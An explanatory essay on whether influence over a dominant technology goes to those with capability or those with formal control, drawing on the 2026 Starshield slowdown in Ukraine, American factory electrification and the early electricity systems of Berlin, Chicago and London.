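# Does influence over a dominant technology go to those with the capability or to those with formal control?

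## What the question asks

When a technology comes into general use, people rebuild things such as factories, power grids, companies and laws around it. The question is who decides what form these take. On one view, the people who decide in practice are those who have the most capable technology and can build or run it. On the opposing view, the owners, regulators and governments who hold the right to decide still do so. The dispute goes back at least to nineteenth-century arguments about the steam mill, and it has returned with artificial intelligence (AI).

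A dispute over a satellite link in October 2026 shows how the right to decide can be separate from the ability to act. Ukraine's army guides many of its drones through Starshield, the military version of the Starlink internet service run by the American company SpaceX. In mid-October the terminals stopped working on fast-moving objects, then worked again only at speeds up to about 160 km/h, which hampered the interceptors that shoot down Russian drones. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, in the Straits Times, cites two US officials and a Western official who traced the order to the White House without naming anyone there. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that the US government owns and controls Starshield and therefore decides on any limits. President Trump denied having asked for one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the cut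 himself, according to Alpert's opinion piece *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country* (2026). In late November senators were still demanding answers from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026), and nobody had publicly verified what the contract allowed.

The name "Starshield" causes part of the confusion. Hindustan Times' *Starshield, the SpaceX satellite service Ukraine's drones rely on* explains that it covers both a service that SpaceX sells to governments over its own satellites and a separate network that the US government owns. It is unclear whether the government's network serves Ukraine at all. Ukraine neither owns nor controls the system. On Musk's account, Washington had the right to decide and SpaceX had the technical means to slow the link, while Ukraine's army, which depended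 on the link, had neither.

### Terms

*Influence* here means a party's power to change what a society builds or does. We measure it by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if that party had chosen otherwise. Ukrainians could not make that comparison in October. In *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*, Cybernews quotes an adviser to President Zelensky as saying "we can only guess" about who would decide and who influenced the decision.

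The comparison can fail when both parties want the same outcome. Suppose the White House and Musk both wanted the limit. If either had changed position, the other might still have brought the limit about, and the comparison would then absurdly credit neither with any influence. Cases in which the parties wanted different things are therefore better evidence.

*Capability* is what a system, or the people who can build and run it, can do that others cannot. *Formal control* is the recognised right to decide, whether from ownership, a contract, corporate office, a licence or a law. A party can hold this right without using it. For example, the Pentagon's watchdog turned down a bipartisan request to investigate disruptions to Starlink service in Ukraine (Associated Press, *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine*, 2026).

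*Infrastructure* means the shared physical and economic systems on which other activity depends, such as grids, factories, networks, standards and finance. A *dominant technology* is one so widely used that people design their other investments to fit it. A technology can be dominant even if none of its suppliers is. Electricity, for example, is dominant in every rich country, and in many of them households can switch suppliers in an afternoon. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) describes SpaceX, by contrast, as having close to a monopoly on the mobile, low-delay satellite links that modern armies want.

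### Firms, countries or the systems themselves

The claim that influence follows capability can mean that influence goes to the firms with the best technology, to the countries that have that technology, or to the AI systems themselves. People who argue about the claim often have different versions in mind, and evidence for one version may not support another.

In the Starshield case, if Musk ordered the limit, a firm set the terms of another country's air defence. If a White House official ordered it, the firm carried out a decision of its own government, and the case doesn't support the version about firms. Either way, the case supports the version about countries, because Musk and the official are both American. Neither Ukraine nor Poland could lift the limit itself, although Poland pays about $50 million a year for Starlink service in Ukraine, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk's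 Starlink Admission Sparks Global Race for Independent Satellite Networks*. Averre adds that the United States has long gained influence over allies by selling them superior weapons along with the spare parts and maintenance. A satellite link makes the buyer more dependent, because the supplier provides it continuously and can change it at any time.

How long such influence lasts depends on how soon the customer can switch to another supplier. The European Union is building its own constellation, IRIS², but expects the first launches only in 2029. In October 2026, a Ukrainian and a Danish company tested the first satellite of a planned Ukrainian network. A SpaceX rocket had carried the satellite to orbit.

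The version about AI systems has no counterpart in the history of electricity. Some of the people who build AI wonder what it might want, a question nobody asked about dynamos. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable models, compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and fears that they are creatures. But an AI system would hold influence only if its own choices made the difference, beyond the choices of the people who trained and deployed it. The claim that AI systems hold such influence is much stronger than either of the other two, and the success of AI companies does not establish it.

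### Causing a change and steering it

To influence a change, a party needs an aim and a real choice between alternatives, and that choice has to affect the result. Something can have a large effect without meeting these conditions. The electric motor led manufacturers to rearrange their factories, but it had no aim. Butterick makes the same point in *Extinction-level capitalism* with the Colorado River, which carved the Grand Canyon without intending to.

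*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It distinguishes the *entity* that sets goals from the *system* that the entity deploys to reach them. A ministry or a company can be an entity, while a power grid is a system. Whether a given AI is only a system or has itself begun to set goals is a question of fact about that AI. Influence requires less than control in this sense. A government whose blunder wrecks an industry had influence over the industry, even though it got nothing it wanted.

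Arguments about AI often confuse having a large effect on something with being able to choose what that effect is. One such argument is that AI will reorganise the economy, so AI has enormous power over the economy, so those who build AI, or the AI systems themselves, will decide how the economy works. The second step uses "power" to mean the size of an effect, but the conclusion requires the power to choose among outcomes, which a large effect doesn't imply. The makers of electric motors, for example, did not govern twentieth-century industry, even though their motors transformed it.

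The opposite inference, that nobody could have steered some past change because nobody did, is just as bad. One party's loss also need not be another's gain. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. They place their account close to the literature on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people may lose control of the economy, culture and the state in small steps.

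### Determinism and its critics

*Technological determinism* is the doctrine that technology develops by its own logic, with inventions arriving in a more or less fixed order, and that each invention determines the social arrangements around it. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Many accounts trace the doctrine to the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), though Marx had already written in 1847 that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists.

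*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the bluntest recent statement of the view that people don't control where AI development leads. The three wrote it for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and it ends with an invitation to apply for a job there. They liken humanity less to a ship's captain than to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". People can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the bottom. They give two kinds of evidence. First, inventors working independently often invent the same thing at nearly the same time. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Second, isolated societies develop similar technologies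 and institutions. When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, societies in the Americas had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years, yet he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

Barnett and colleagues consider the obvious counterexamples. They argue that regulators were able to nearly end nuclear power in the United States because coal, gas and hydroelectric plants do much the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning is harder to explain away, but they argue that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail where it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, and that AI which replaces human workers outright is such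 a technology.

That is a serious argument about whether a technology arrives, but it is much weaker on who decides what happens next, and some of its own examples count against it there. Bell and Gray may have been interchangeable as inventors, but Bell got the patent, which gave his company the exclusive right to the telephone in the United States until the 1890s, and that formal right determined which firm built the network. Likewise, the physicists who designed nuclear weapons do not decide when to use them. Barnett and colleagues also grant that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which would give them considerable influence over it.

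Their argument is also hard to use in support of the view that the most capable decide, because determinism, taken seriously, leaves nobody with influence. If rivals would build the same thing anyway, the leading developer has hardly more influence than the regulator. A firm that builds it a year before its nearest competitor has brought it forward by about a year. Barnett and colleagues accept something like this when they say that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it.

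In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that people can practise differential technology development, speeding up some technologies relative to others. A broader tradition holds that society shapes technology through how people use, regulate and fund it. The historian David Nye notes that most historians of technology reject determinism, though it remains popular with the public. A Hoover Institution publication applies the social view to AI, claiming that its "fate and meaning will be derived from the uses that humans design". This is only an assertion, and it leaves open the disputed question of which humans do the designing.

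### The argument for capability

One can think that influence follows capability without being a determinist. The argument needs four premises:

1. Infrastructure reorganises around a dominant technology.
2. The technology, and not its governance, fixes the form that the reorganisation takes.
3. Holders of formal rights defer to those who know more.
4. The result is too costly to reverse.

Gwern argues in *Automation As Colonization Wave* that existing companies are built so thoroughly around human workers that owners must rethink how the companies are organised before automation pays. This is a reason to expect the reorganisation, but it also makes the process slow, which gives regulators and owners time to act.

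The claim about form is the most contested of the four. The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a careful version of it in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), arguing that some technologies demand a particular kind of authority. His example was the atomic bomb, which needs a centralised chain of command. But that need does not determine who is in command.

Max Weber distinguished the formal right to give a command from the probability that others will obey it. Economists use the term *real authority* for effective power over a decision, regardless of who has the right to make it. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) applies Weber's distinction to companies that let AI agents act on their behalf. Shariff proposes measuring the gap between a company's written authority and the authority its staff actually exercise, and expects leverage to move to whoever sets an agent's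 objectives and permissions. No one has yet tried this measurement in a real firm.

The last premise is about *lock-in*, a state in which past adoption makes switching too costly even when something better exists. Without lock-in, owners and governments could leave the decision to the experts for a decade and then take it back.

The premises are in tension. If the technology completely fixed the form of the new infrastructure, the experts would have nothing to decide, so deferring to them matters only if several designs would work. The argument therefore needs a moderate version of the second premise, in which the technology rules out most designs but leaves a few that only specialists can tell apart. Lock-in is also a difficulty for the argument, because it preserves whatever was built. If a city council chose the layout of the grid, lock-in would entrench the council's choice as firmly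 as an engineer's.

### Two tests

Two comparisons help separate capability from formal control. The first is between places that adopted the same machines under different laws or owners. If they built different things, formal control mattered. The second is between decisions made before and after one party gained or lost know-how, while the law and ownership stayed the same. If the decisions changed with the know-how, capability mattered. Both comparisons can show an effect, since a decision may depend on both rights and capability.

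A single historical comparison can seldom separate the effects of capability from those of formal control. Cities with different laws also differ in wealth and geography, and a capable firm can use its profits to buy or lobby for rights that it lacked.

Starshield, the service SpaceX sells to governments, runs over the same satellites as ordinary Starlink but on different terms, so the two come unusually close to a clean case of the same technology under different rights. Musk wrote that SpaceX had closed a "loophole" through which Ukraine's forces used commercial Starlink for strikes, against its terms of service, and that only the US government could change anything about Starshield. If he is right, the contract determined who decided. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to know whether the company was making "life-or-death decisions"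 on its own, IBTimes UK reported. The government contract made little practical difference if the company was doing so.

The other comparison keeps every contract as it was but supposes that Ukraine had a second supplier as good as the first. Europe's one large alternative, OneWeb, sells terminals that cost as much as $10,000, and its backpack model weighs around nine kilograms. If soldiers could have switched to something as light and cheap as a Starlink terminal, the speed limit would have hurt them far less, whoever ordered it.

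## How factories were rebuilt around the electric motor

The argument for capability assumes that infrastructure reorganises around a dominant technology. American factories offer a good test, because they replaced one source of power with another in about thirty years. Around 1900, steam engines made up about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing. By 1929, electric motors made up about 78%, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). For the assumption to hold, though, factory owners must also have changed their buildings and the way people worked in them, and most early buyers of motors changed neither.

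### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a set of *line shafts*, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected them to shorter *countershafts*, and more belts ran from these to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceilings, which could also let fire spread. All the shafting turned from morning to night, even when only a few machines were working. By the estimates Devine collected, turning the shafts took between one-third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

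Manufacturers probably first drove machines with electricity in 1883. Initially, they replaced the steam engine with a large motor. The owners of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in the basement beside the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The current came by overhead line from a dam upriver, which gave the mill cheap water power but changed nothing on the floors where people worked.

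During the 1890s engineers began to use *group drive*, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, was probably the first large example, with 43 motors in perhaps 40 shops. The shafts in different shops no longer had to line up. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a plan that would have been very awkward with belts. Managers could put machines that did related jobs into one department and run it at night without turning the shafts in the others. Many also paid less for fire insurance because they no longer needed holes in the floors and walls.

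The last stage was *unit drive*, in which each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. With the ceiling clear, they could run overhead cranes in any part of the plant and put in skylights. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without adding floor area. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that unit drive made single-storey plants practical, with materials moving through them in a line.

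Salesmen had first promised lower coal bills. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Higher output mattered far more. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had raised output by 20 or 30%, sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power. These men were enthusiasts speaking to technical societies, and factories that gained little had less reason to report it, so Crocker's figures probably overstate the typical gain.

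Nobody counted how many factories used each system, so Devine dates the spread of unit drive to the 1920s from indirect evidence. Engineers argued about its merits throughout the first quarter of the century. Toolmakers were slow to redesign their machines for it. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products. The spread of unit drive also shows in statistics on power capacity, because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine, while machines in a group rarely peaked together. Power capacity per unit of capital had hardly changed since 1889, but it rose by more than a third between 1919 and 1929.

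At about the same time, growth in manufacturing output per man-hour rose from 1.3% a year before 1919 to 3.1% a year between 1919 and 1953. Devine's table implies about 5.6% a year for the 1920s alone. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by 50% over the next ten years.

Manufacturers rebuilt their factories around the electric motor, but a new technology doesn't always lead to this much rebuilding. When American manufacturers moved from water power to steam earlier in the nineteenth century, they changed their factory designs far less, because a steam engine turned the same kind of shafts as a water wheel. How much people rebuild depends on whether the new technology removes a constraint that shaped the old buildings.

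### Why it took forty years

The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous. David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, were visible "everywhere but in the economic statistics". He was answering economists puzzled that computers had done so little for measured productivity. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, and *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that they took roughly two more decades to supply half.

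He gave several reasons, the most important being that the old factories still worked. The owner of a usable steam plant compared the full cost of a new factory with only the running cost of the old one, so the new one had to be much better to justify building it. Many owners compromised by adding motors to their existing shafts, which brought some of the savings but little freedom to rearrange the work.

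Electricity was also expensive at first. Its real price fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, according to *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). Large central power stations with steam turbines accounted for much of the later fall. Factories generated their own current for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought the current for 57% of it from utilities.

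Even with cheap power, someone had to work out how to design a factory without shafts. Engineers were calling for new machine tools in technical journals in 1904, but a 1928 textbook still described motors built into the tool as only a trend. A new technology yields little without *complementary investment*, which is spending on buildings, skills and organisation. David adds new forms of legal property, new regulation and new habits of mind to the list, and says that putting them in place usually takes decades. Finance belongs on the list too. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), studied individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and traced delays in adoption partly to the state of financial markets and electricity transmission.

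The largest gains also come late for a purely arithmetical reason. Let *s* be the share of output that comes from new-style factories, and *g* the fraction by which those factories cut unit costs. Average cost is then proportional to 1 − *gs*, and productivity grows at *g* × (the speed at which *s* is rising) ÷ (1 − *gs*). If adoption follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, *s* rises fastest at one-half. The divisor is still shrinking then, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, at *s* = (1 − √(1 − *g*)) ÷ *g*. If new-style factories cut unit costs by 20%, the peak comes when they produce about 53% of output. American factories passed the halfway mark in electrification around 1919, just before the productivity surge of the 1920s.

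David warned against treating this calculation as a forecast. It assumes that adoption continues, and he insisted that the path of any new technology depends on private decisions and public policies not yet made. He therefore disagrees with the determinists, even though his best-known example is often used to reassure people that a technology's gains will come.

### How much of the growth came from motors

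Economists measure the overall gain with *total factor productivity* (TFP), the growth in output beyond the growth in labour, capital and other inputs. TFP in American manufacturing grew about 0.2% a year between 1909 and 1919 and 5.3% a year between 1919 and 1929. David compared industries and found that TFP growth had picked up most where motors had spread fastest on the factory floor. He tied about half of the five-point acceleration to that spread.

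Cause and effect are hard to separate in a comparison of this kind. An industry that was booming for other reasons would have built more new factories, which were the ones with unit drive. It would then have had both more motors and faster growth, even if the motors had contributed little to that growth.

The labor market was changing too, and in their later work David and Wright themselves call a narrow technological explanation inadequate. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, but war interrupted the flow and legislation in the early 1920s shut it off. Hourly industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright argue that these changes and electrification reinforced each other, because unreliable staff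 did more harm in an electrified plant.

Better management is another possible explanation for the improvement. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, a longer version of his article, discusses the historian Alfred Chandler's view that large companies run by salaried managers drove the improvement by coordinating the flow of goods. In the early 1920s, Henry Ford cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4, largely by taking control of his suppliers and transport. Electric motors helped on the factory floor, but they don't account for shorter waits at the mines and railways. Ford's Highland Park assembly plant used both group and unit drive, so mass production did not require a motor on every machine.

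The most direct challenge comes from Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They rebuilt the productivity figures for 38 sectors of the American economy between 1899 and 1941 and ran a regression similar to David's on the new data. They reject the claim that electricity drove growth through *spillovers*, meaning gains in other industries beyond what those industries paid for. Their disagreement with earlier work is partly about measurement. They estimate that labour quality improved by about 0.8% a year, against 0.3% in the older figures, because workers within each occupation were better educated, so some of the growth that economists had attributed to technology was due to schooling.

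Both sides agree that the gains of the 1920s were widespread. David and Wright found faster productivity growth in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries and took that as a sign of a common cause such as electricity. Bakker and colleagues denied that electricity explains this breadth in an earlier version of their paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *What was 19th and early 20th century TFP?*, 2016). They pointed instead to the American economy's unusual ability to replace old firms and methods with new ones. Even so, they attribute just under 40% of TFP growth from 1899 to 1941 to a handful of "great inventions", including electricity, before counting spillovers.

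David's "half" is therefore best treated as a high estimate. The weaker claim, that factories which electrified did better, has firmer support. Damron compared manufacturers directly and found that those who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't. That result comes from a single state, but it doesn't depend on comparing whole industries, and it is enough to support the first premise. People had good reason to rebuild factories around the motor, whether it produced half of the decade's acceleration or a fifth.

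### Who decided what to build

Owners decided when to rebuild. Few would write off working equipment early, and the electricity companies had much more success with firms that were putting up new buildings. Some owners never changed, and one shoe factory in Maine ran its machines from electrically driven line shafts until 1962. If the technology had forced the decision, competitors would have put that factory out of business decades earlier.

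Suppliers influenced what owners thought possible. In 1893, a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, took bids for electric power. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske each proposed the usual arrangement, with large motors turning line shafts. S. B. Paine, a salesman for General Electric, proposed seventeen smaller motors on the ceiling, each driving a group of machines. They would run on alternating current and give off no sparks, which mattered in a room full of cotton lint. The owners accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive. The mill would almost certainly have had line shafts without Paine's offer, and it would also have had them if the owners had chosen a cheaper bid. Both parties therefore had influence as defined here, but Paine needed the owners' consent to build anything, and they had two other suppliers to choose from.

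Small firms were in a weaker position. Many had rented space in large buildings, where the rent included power from the landlord's shaft, and had no engineers of their own. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to design and install the system for free. Sarah Sheridan, who ran its sales department, used engineers to sell higher output along with the electricity. A customer without engineers kept the right to refuse but could hardly judge the company's advice. The company also earned more if the customer used more current, so their interests only partly matched.

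The motor's physical properties also limited the choice of factory design by changing which designs were worth paying for, but they left several open. Shafts suited a long building with machines in parallel rows but not a plant with six separate wings, whereas motors made both possible. As late as 1926, F. H. Penney, an engineer at General Electric, wrote that it was hard to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing all the conditions in the particular factory. It is also sometimes unclear whether the motor changed manufacturing or suited changes already under way. Early alternating-current motors were cheap and simple but could not easily change speed. Manufacturers were meanwhile moving to specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speeds, and Devine could not tell whether the motors had caused that shift or merely benefited from it.

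Japan offers the clearest evidence that motors did not determine the size of a business. Motors powered a works of nearly twelve acres at Schenectady, but in Japan they let small weaving sheds that could not have afforded a steam engine switch from hand looms to power looms. After 1921, two large new companies tried to dominate the Japanese match market. According to David and Wright, the many small factories survived by installing German-designed machines that small motors could run.

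Motors alone didn't determine how workers fared either. Some historians connect electrification in Europe with closer managerial control over the pace of work. David and Wright argue that in America unit drive gave individual workers more room to specialise and use their judgement. Damron found that in North Carolina average wages rose with electrification, skilled workers gained most, and labour's share of income fell. Who benefited in America depended partly on Congress, whose immigration laws made labour more expensive just as unit drive was spreading. Those laws changed how factories developed, though the members who voted for them weren't trying to redesign factories.

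Governments also affected the price of power. According to David and Wright, utilities found it easier to raise capital for large regional networks once regulation had largely moved from town governments to the states. Other places with different rules developed very different power systems. A factory owner deciding whether to rebuild in 1920 was therefore responding partly to the cost of generating electricity and partly to the kind of electricity company that legislators had allowed.

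### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Economists call electricity a *general-purpose technology*. David and Wright take their definition from Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw: such a technology has wide scope for improvement, has a broad range of uses, can go into many products and processes, and works best with other technologies. The last property explains why users matter so much. Cheaper and better motors made it more worthwhile to redesign machine tools, and better machine tools made motors more valuable. An inventor who sells the motor captures only part of that gain. But the category is loose, with lists now running from the waterwheel to the laser and even including the factory system, and David and Wright worry that the idea is getting out of hand.

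The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied the idea to rivalry between states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, and that this depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. A common view is that a country rises by inventing new technologies first and dominating the industries that produce them. Ding's main example from the late nineteenth century is machine tools. Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading mechanised production with interchangeable parts across many industries. If he is right, the capability that matters to a country is the ability to use a technology, which it can have without being the inventor.

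The history of factory electrification partly supports his view. A country that adopts a technology later can avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Japan relied entirely on borrowed technology, yet by 1930 its factories were more fully electrified than America's. Total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew by about 2.9% a year between 1908 and 1938, slightly faster than in the United States. Britain started late and began building a national grid only at the end of the 1920s, but its factories had caught up with America's in the use of electric power by the end of the 1930s.

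Britain is also a problem for the simplest version of the argument, because its use of motors caught up but its productivity did not. TFP in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate of the 1920s. Some of that gap comes from the choice of years, since American growth fell to just under 2% after 1929. To explain the rest, David and Wright point to American employers' long experience with high wages and to the spread of high schools, whose graduates could learn one new routine after another. Ding also stresses skills, so this explanation adds to his argument without contradicting it, but it means that we cannot tell which country gains most by counting motors or using any other measure of adoption.

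The American case alone can't settle whether invention or diffusion mattered more. As Bakker and colleagues note, the United States was at the forefront of developing electricity, mass production and the internal combustion engine, and its producers were also unusually good at putting new technology to use. A defender of the older view can therefore attribute to the inventions what Ding attributes to their spread.

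A more serious objection is that Ding explains economic strength rather than influence, and a country can grow rich on a technology that a foreign supplier has the power to withdraw. The inventors of electric motors had little of that power. A manufacturer who bought a motor owned it, and Japanese firms were soon making small motors themselves. Ukraine's army, by contrast, did not own the Starshield system and had no ready substitute for it.

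## Why Berlin, Chicago and London built different power systems

In 1910 one private company sold most of Chicago's public electricity supply, and another did the same in Berlin under an agreement with the city. London had about 70 local suppliers, roughly as many power stations, and ten different frequencies. Engineers in all three cities could buy much the same machines. The second premise of the argument for capability is that the technology fixes the form of the system, whoever governs it. If that were true, the three cities' systems should have looked alike.

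The historian Thomas Hughes made this comparison in *Networks of Power* (1983), which gives each city a chapter with his verdict in the title. Berlin is "The Coordination of Technology and Politics", Chicago "The Dominance of Technology" and London "The Primacy of Politics". His verdict on London has held up well, but the one on Chicago looks too simple beside *The Electric City* (Platt, 1991), a history of the Chicago system drawn largely from the power company's own archives.

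### The rules in each city

Britain regulated electricity supply before it was widespread. Under the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, a public supplier needed permission from the Board of Trade, usually through an order that Parliament had to approve. Each order covered a fixed area, capped the price and let the local authority buy out a private company after 21 years, a period Parliament extended to 42 in 1888. In London the areas followed old local boundaries. West London favoured private companies and east London favoured municipal supply, according to the London Museum's *When did London get electricity?*. The companies sold much of their current as luxury lighting for hotels, public buildings and rich households, and no single tariff applied across the city. The railways, which could have been their biggest customers, had their own power stations at Lots Road and Neasden.

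In 1905 the consulting engineer Charles Merz was the leading advocate of a bill to bring order to London's electricity supply. Hughes recounts in *Managing Change* that the bill failed because local interests were too strong in Parliament. David Lloyd George, the future prime minister, told Merz that electricity supply was a matter of politics, not engineering.

Merz was building one of the best power systems in the world 250 miles to the north, so ignorance can't explain what happened in London. By 1916 a network planned largely by his firm supplied mines, ironworks and shipyards across 1,400 square miles around Newcastle, almost all of it at one voltage and one frequency. Parliament had legislated for both places, and both could hire the same engineers. But Newcastle had more heavy industry, which uses power steadily, so the difference isn't due to local politics alone.

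Berlin's electricity supplier belonged to the group, later known as AEG, that Emil Rathenau founded in 1883 to exploit Edison's patents in Germany. The supplier needed the city's permission to lay cables in the streets, and in return it paid the city a share of its receipts. It ran a few large stations and concentrated on factories and transport, with little interest in poorer households. In *What's Old Is New Again*, the energy lawyer Sourgens describes Hughes's account of Berlin as a bargain in which the city supported the business and the business kept extending the service. The bargain broke down in the First World War, when the city bought out the company, whose managers had run the system for thirty years without acquiring the right to keep it.

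Chicago's council gave almost anyone a franchise, which was permission to run wires through the streets. When Samuel Insull, an Englishman who had been Edison's secretary, took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892, it had at least twenty rivals. Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron* lists estimates from just over 20 companies to 45. By 1898 Insull had bought out nearly all of them. His company promoted electricity for the masses, but in 1912 it served only about 16% of the city's families, even though the household price per unit had fallen by about 40% in ten years.

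### Load factor

An electricity company could not store its product cheaply, so it had to own enough generators for the busiest hour of the year and leave many of them idle the rest of the time. *Load factor*, the average load divided by the peak load, measures how fully a company uses the equipment it needs to meet that peak. At a load factor of 25%, the average load is a quarter of the peak.

In an imaginary town, lamps need 1,000 kilowatts (kW) for six hours in the evening and 100 kW for ten hours in the day. Factories need 800 kW during those ten daytime hours and 100 kW in the evening. Nobody uses power overnight. Each kilowatt of equipment costs its owner 12 cents a day, mostly in interest, whether it runs or not.

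| Customers | Peak load | Energy sold per day | Load factor | Equipment cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps only | 1,000 kW | 7,000 kWh | 29% | 1.7¢ |
| Factories only | 800 kW | 8,600 kWh | 45% | 1.1¢ |
| Both | 1,100 kW | 15,600 kWh | 59% | 0.8¢ |

Two separate companies would need 1,800 kW of equipment, while one company serving everybody would need 1,100 kW. A company that already supplies the lamps can take on the factories by adding 100 kW. The extra equipment costs $12 a day, or about 0.14¢ for each kilowatt-hour the factories use, plus fuel. The company can charge the factories far less than they would pay to run their own generators and still make a profit.

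This arithmetic, the idea behind Chicago's success, is why Insull wanted customers of every kind, and all of them. He learned it from a meter invented by Arthur Wright, who managed the town council's electricity works in Brighton, about fifty miles from London. The meter recorded a customer's peak demand as well as total consumption. Insull used it to charge a high rate for the first units each month, which paid for the customer's share of the equipment, and a much lower rate after that. In 1898 the average household's price fell from 19.5¢ to 13.33¢ per kilowatt-hour.

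The largest potential customers were the street and elevated railways, which in 1902 used more than three times as much electricity as all of Insull's customers combined. They were busiest during the morning and evening rush but also ran through the middle of the day, when demand on his generators was low. He offered one elevated line a rate of less than 1¢ per kilowatt-hour, plus a yearly charge for its peak demand. The line had to guarantee a load factor of at least 35% or pay as if it had reached 35%. Between 1902 and 1907, transport rose from about 6% to 56% of his companies' output. Platt reports that the companies' overall load factor rose from 30% to 40% in the decade after 1898.

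Demand on this scale made larger machines worthwhile. In 1901 General Electric offered Insull a 1,000 kW steam turbine, the largest it had. He insisted on at least 5,000 kW and took on the risk of making it work commercially. By 1907 his engineers were installing 12,000 kW turbines that cost no more and took up no more room than the first ones.

### How Insull got his monopoly

Load factor explains why a monopoly was cheaper, but Insull also needed legal rights to get one. He persuaded the president of General Electric to sell no generating equipment to anyone else in Cook County, which includes Chicago. At the time, General Electric held almost every important patent that Westinghouse didn't hold. Even a rival with the council's permission to dig up the streets would have had no generating equipment.

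In 1897 Chicago's aldermen created a company on paper, Commonwealth Electric, and gave it a fifty-year franchise so that Insull would have to pay dearly for it. But Insull had exclusive access to the machinery, so nobody else could equip the company, and they sold it to him for what Platt calls a nominal amount. He then used its franchise to buy out the suppliers in the residential districts. His access to machinery had proved more powerful than the council's control of the streets. "The Dominance of Technology" obscures the fact that this access rested on patents and contracts, which are formal rights too.

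It was also technically possible for buildings to generate their own electricity, and many hotels, department stores and factories did, often with boilers they needed anyway for heat. Owners in Chicago installed 121 new private plants in 1900 and 76 in 1905, but only 17 in 1910. Insull set up a company to pipe steam into downtown buildings so that their owners would have less reason to keep a boiler. Platt concludes that business decisions, public policy and consumer preference, "not the inexorable logic of the machine", explain why the big central station won.

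In 1905 the state of Illinois gave its cities the power to set electricity rates. Chicago's consulting engineers studied Insull's business for three months and admitted that they had to accept his figures. The company's lawyer, William Beale, was the main author of the ordinance that followed. It left the company free to divide costs among most kinds of customer, and the city would get about $1 million over four years. Mayor Edward Dunne vetoed it in 1906. By the time the council passed a new version in 1908, critics had won an annual inspection of the books, a cap on retail power rates and a power to order new lines, but Insull kept his rate structure.

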